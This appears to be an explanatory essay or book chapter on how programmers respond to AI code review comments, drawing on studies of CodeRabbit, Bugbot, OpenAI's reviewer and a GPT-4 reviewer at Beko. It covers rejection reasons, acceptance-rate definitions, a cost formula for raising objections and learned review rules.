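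The record shows what the author decided, but not whether she was right.

### Why programmers rejected CodeRabbit's objections

In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 31,073 review comments with human replies from 239 open-source projects. CodeRabbit, the most installed code review app on GitHub, posted all the comments between its release in September 2023 and September 2025. The researchers sorted 297 of the replies by hand, checked that GPT-5.1's labels mostly agreed with theirs, and then had it sort the rest.

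Programmers accepted 36.4% of the comments, by changing the code or by opening a ticket to deal with the problem later. They took another 7.3% to a colleague for discussion and rejected 56.3%. The rejection figure may be too high, because any reply that neither agreed nor tagged a colleague counted as a rejection, including a question to CodeRabbit.

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections | What CodeRabbit objected to | What the author answered |
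|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 43.3% | The code could go on requesting new pages forever | The server decides whether there is another page |
| Deliberate trade-off | 23.7% | A function doesn't handle errors | "No error handling intended during this prototype phase." |
| Personal preference | 18.3% | A loop could replace some repetitive tests | The tests are readable as they are |
| Out of scope | 10.0% | Some styling code might not work | This pull request is about something else |
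| Redundant | 4.7% | A library is stuck on an old version | A ticket for this already exists |

False alarms, redundant comments and out-of-scope comments, which Lin and colleagues call "invalid", made up 58.0% of the rejections. But an out-of-scope comment can still be true. False alarms alone accounted for about 24% of all comments with replies.

In 43.4% of the false alarms, CodeRabbit had misread the code it was reviewing. For example, it warned that a function used two names that the file never imported, and the author replied that the function no longer existed. In another 10.3%, it had missed something in a different file. The author could therefore correct just over half of the false alarms by pointing CodeRabbit to code it could read. Most of the others arose because CodeRabbit poorly understood how the whole system was meant to work, which the author may have to explain.

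Some of these false alarms may have been sound objections. In one case, CodeRabbit flagged putting a user's ID in a certain field as insecure, and the programmer replied that the ID would be needed later. The study counts this as a false alarm, but needing the ID doesn't show that the field is a safe place for it.

About three quarters of CodeRabbit's comments concerned whether the code would work, and the rest concerned how easy it would be to understand and maintain. Programmers rejected both kinds equally often, but for different reasons.

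| Outcome | Comments on function (23,581) | Comments on maintainability (7,492) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 36.5% | 35.8% |
| Discussed | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Rejected as invalid | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Rejected as a trade-off or preference | 21.1% | 31.6% |

When a programmer rejects a comment about whether code works, she is most often disputing a fact, and she can settle the dispute by running the code or pointing to a line. When she rejects a comment about maintainability, she more often agrees with the facts but has different priorities. Explaining the problem better won't change her mind, but the AI could avoid some of these objections if it knew that the code was a prototype.

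CodeRabbit improved over the two years. The share of its comments that programmers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month. When programmers rejected a comment, it was less often because the comment was invalid and more often because they had made a deliberate trade-off, so knowing what the programmer intended is becoming a larger part of the problem.

All these figures leave out the comments that nobody answered. CodeRabbit opened 332,693 comment threads in these projects, and only about 9% got a reply. The share of comments that programmers accepted could be anywhere from 3%, if they ignored every comment they didn't answer, to 94%, if they fixed everything those comments raised.

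### How human reviewers compare

Even when nobody answers a review comment, the merged code can show whether the programmer adopted its suggestion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, 56% of which an AI had started. Reviewers on GitHub can include replacement code in a comment, and the researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if the merged code had moved closer to the replacement than to the original. Programmers adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' 88,011 suggestions and 56.5% of the human reviewers' 25,673.

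Zhong and colleagues read the replies to 383 AI suggestions that programmers had not adopted to find out why. In 28.7% of cases the suggested code was wrong, and in 16.4% it was unnecessary. But in 24.0% the programmer had fixed the problem another way. These programmers accepted the AI's objection but not its fix, so a count of adopted suggestions understates how often its objections succeed.

AI and human reviewers also write differently. On code written by humans, 87.7% of AI comments pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix without asking anything, compared with 31.3% of human comments. In nearly a third of their comments, human reviewers were mainly trying to understand the code. A human reviewer who asks first may discover that an objection is mistaken before making it. Human suggestions that passed on knowledge of the project, such as the new name of a class, had the highest adoption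 rate (75.8%), and AI reviewers rarely made suggestions of this kind.

Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI started ended without a reply. For human-written code, 24.5% of these unanswered conversations led to a related change, compared with 19.1% when a person replied and 7.2% after another exchange. People therefore seem somewhat more likely to reply when they don't intend to make the change, which would make CodeRabbit's 36.4% look worse than its overall record.

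An earlier study, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), found an even larger gap between human and AI reviewers. It compared four AI review tools running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with human reviewers on the same projects. Later changes addressed 60% of the human comments, but only 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool.

The two tools that commented on specific lines had rates of 19.2% and 6.5%. The two that reviewed whole files, leaving the programmer to work out which lines the comments referred to, had rates of 4.2% and 0.9%. This fits the advice to give a precise location, but the tools also differed in their instructions and models. When Sun and colleagues counted only specific, actionable comments from GPT-4 models, one whole-file tool (16.4%) had a higher rate than one of the line-level tools (7.1%).

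Programmers acted on 23.2% of the actionable AI comments that were more than about half code, compared with 4.2% of those that contained no code. Some may have pasted in the suggested code without checking it.

In one of the study's cases, an AI reviewer requested a test to confirm that a data set kept its exact first and last points after the program thinned it out. An experienced developer objected that thinning naturally drops points. The AI answered that the time range should stay the same, and the developer agreed but pointed out that rounding would make an exact comparison fail. The AI then proposed a check that allowed for rounding, and the developer added it. The developer could correct the mistaken part of the objection and keep the sound part because the AI had stated exactly what the test should compare and why.

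### Why the acceptance rates differ so much

Companies report much higher rates. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied an AI reviewer based on GPT-4 at Beko, a home appliance maker. Programmers there had to label each comment before they could close a pull request, and they marked 73.8% of 1,408 comments as "Resolved". *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. Cursor, which sells a reviewer called Bugbot, reports a rate of 78% for Bugbot and 49% for CodeRabbit (Zhao, *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*).

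| Source | Reviewer | Which comments | What counted as acceptance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Four early GitHub tools | English comments in merged pull requests | A later change dealt with at least one specific point | 0.9–19.2% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 AI reviewers | Those with replacement code | The merged code moved toward the replacement | 16.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit | Those with a reply | The author agreed to act | 36.4% |
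| Zhao | CodeRabbit | Those on public projects | An AI judged that the merged code addressed the comment | 49.0% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | OpenAI's reviewer | Those on OpenAI's own code | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Cihan and colleagues | A GPT-4 reviewer at Beko | Those with a final label | The author chose "Resolved" | 73.8% |
| Zhao | Bugbot | Those on public projects | An AI judged that the merged code addressed the comment | 78.1% |

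Much of the spread comes from differences in what each study counted. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault. Programmers at Beko could close a discussion by choosing a label, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have chosen "Resolved" for comments they never acted on. In 11.2% of the replies that Zhong and colleagues read, the code's author claimed to have fixed the problem but the researchers found no matching change. Those cases would probably have counted as resolved at Beko.

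How often programmers act on AI comments also depends on who they are. Programmers at Beko resolved 55% of the comments on one project and 90% on another, using the same tool and rules. In the study by Sun and colleagues, newcomers to a project acted on about 16% of the actionable AI comments, and the most experienced contributors on about 3%. This may be because newcomers make more mistakes, or because they are less sure of themselves when an AI objects to their code.

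The tools have also improved. Three of these figures are for CodeRabbit's tools, including the 19.2%, which was for an early one. But the three rates are each defined differently, and the highest comes from a competitor, so it's unclear from them how much of the rise is real.

Zhao treats the comments that programmers didn't resolve as false positives. In the CodeRabbit study, however, 42% of rejections concerned trade-offs and preferences, which contradicts this. The resolved comments weren't necessarily all right either, since a programmer can, like Ana, have a high acceptance rate while catching few of the AI's errors.

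### When an objection is worth raising

Programmers spend time even on the objections they reject. At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced an AI reviewer, though it fell on one of the three projects. The AI left 3.65 comments per pull request, compared with 0.31 from human reviewers before the change, and the human reviewers kept commenting about as often. Some of the extra time may have gone into worthwhile fixes, but one developer complained, "Sometimes the mistakes it thinks it finds are not mistakes at all."

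Trębacz and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula:

*Value of an objection = (chance it is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)*

Ignoring the last term for now, an objection is worth raising if the chance that it is right is greater than the time needed to check it divided by the time it would save. Suppose the programmer would lose 30 minutes if she discovered the empty-list problem in the test-score function later. She needs 6 minutes to work out what the objection means and whether it is true if the AI writes only "This function may fail", but 1 minute if it names line 12 and the empty list.

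| What the fault would cost later | Chance needed with a 6-minute check | Chance needed with a 1-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20% | 3% |
| 5 minutes | Never worth raising | 20% |

The AI can therefore raise objections it is less sure of, and point out smaller faults, if it gives a precise location and reason. The last term of the formula raises the standard for objecting. If each false alarm takes another 4 minutes, perhaps because the programmer sometimes makes a needless change, the chances needed for the 30-minute fault rise to 29% and 15%.

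Weak objections also reduce the value of strong ones. Suppose an AI reviewer makes 10 comments that each have an 80% chance of being right, and each right one saves the programmer 30 minutes. If each comment takes 6 minutes to check, she spends an hour checking and saves four, a net gain of three hours. Now suppose the AI adds 60 comments that each have a 10% chance of being right. She can expect to find 14 real faults among the 70 comments, which saves seven hours, but checking them all also takes seven hours. If she can't tell the strong comments from the weak ones without checking, she gains nothing on average by checking them. If she stops checking, she misses the eight faults she could expect to find from the first 10 comments. If each check took 1 minute, she would gain almost six hours from the same 70 comments.

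Trębacz and colleagues say that people will bypass a noisy reviewer, and OpenAI deliberately let its reviewer miss some faults so that it would raise fewer false alarms. Neither measured how much noise makes people ignore a reviewer. Sun and colleagues found that, in the most popular tool they studied, programmers acted on 12.8% of the actionable comments when projects ran the AI only on request, and on 6.8% when it reviewed everything automatically. Noise may explain some of that difference, but people who ask for a review probably also take more interest in the result. None of these studies followed individual programmers to see when they stopped reading.

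An AI can also do some of the checking before it comments. OpenAI found that a reviewer with access to the whole project and the ability to run code caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines. For example, an AI can call a function with an empty list and read the code that uses it, which takes computing time but saves the programmer time.

The formula leaves out who benefits. The programmer has to check a comment about maintainability, but the benefit may go to a colleague who edits the code two years later. This could be one reason programmers reject so many maintainability comments without disputing the facts. A team might still want the AI to raise them.

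### Storing corrections for later reviews

A correction is more useful if the programmer has to make it only once. The programmer who told CodeRabbit that a ticket for the old library already existed added, "I asked you in the past to create issue for this". For such cases, CodeRabbit stores "Learnings", which include programmers' explicit feedback and lessons the tool has derived itself, and which it can use in later reviews.

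Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* describes a similar system, which the company introduced in April 2026. Bugbot collects downvotes on its comments, programmers' replies to them, and human reviewers' comments about problems it missed. It turns these into candidate rules and tests them against new pull requests. Once a rule has enough support, Bugbot starts using it in reviews, and it disables the rule if reactions turn negative. Programmers can also edit or delete rules.

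Cursor hasn't shown that learned rules work. Bugbot's resolution rate rose from 52% to nearly 80%, but Zhao credits the whole gain to earlier experiments that didn't involve learned rules. More than 110,000 projects had turned learning on and had produced about 44,000 rules, fewer than one for every two projects.

The best evidence on stored rules is *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026), which followed 464 rules for 65 days at a Japanese property technology company. An AI had derived the rules from human reviewers' comments, mostly after a test in which a model failed to make the same point unaided. The AI reviewer cited 259 of the rules at least once, and 94 led to at least one recorded code change. The rules were often used on work by people who had taken no part in the original discussion.

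These rules mostly teach an AI to make objections, while an author's correction usually teaches it to stop making them, but the study found two problems that could affect both. First, the AI stored more than people had said. The researchers closely examined 12 rules, from which the AI reviewer had cited 56 separate clauses as reasons. Only 2 of the clauses were explicit in the original discussion, 38 added something to what a person had written, and 16 had no visible source. For example, if a programmer writes that callers never pass an empty list to one function, an AI might store a rule that functions in this project needn't check their input.

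The second problem is that an AI may ask for a change even when an exception to the rule applies. Asada and colleagues built five cases in which a rule's exception applied, so the AI should not have asked for the change. It asked anyway in four of the five when it had only the original human comment, in two when it had the full rule, which spelled out the exception, and in one when it had neither. Five cases are too few to establish a difference, but they suggest that a past comment can lead an AI to repeat a point where it doesn't apply.

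A stored correction could also suppress valid objections. The AI reviewer in this study withheld about half of its rule-based comments, and the researchers don't know how often it was right to. Neither they nor Cursor measured whether a tool that learns from programmers' corrections stops reporting real faults.

Filtering out comments that programmers are likely to reject may also hide useful ones. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which of CodeRabbit's comments programmers would reject, so that a tool could hold those comments back. The best model caught 87% of the rejected comments, but 32% of the comments it flagged were ones that programmers had accepted or discussed. At the study's overall rejection rate, programmers would reject 56 of every 100 comments. A filter like this would remove about 49 of those 56, but also about 23 of the 44 useful ones, and programmers wouldn't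 know what they had missed.

The risk depends partly on what the tool stores. A downvote records only that someone disliked a comment, which could mean that it was false, badly timed or unwelcome. A written reply can include the reason. Suppose that when the author of the prototype declined to add error handling, the tool had stored "Don't ask for error handling in this project". It would not have raised the objection again when the prototype became a product. If it had stored "Don't ask for error handling while this is a prototype", it would also have recorded when to start objecting again.
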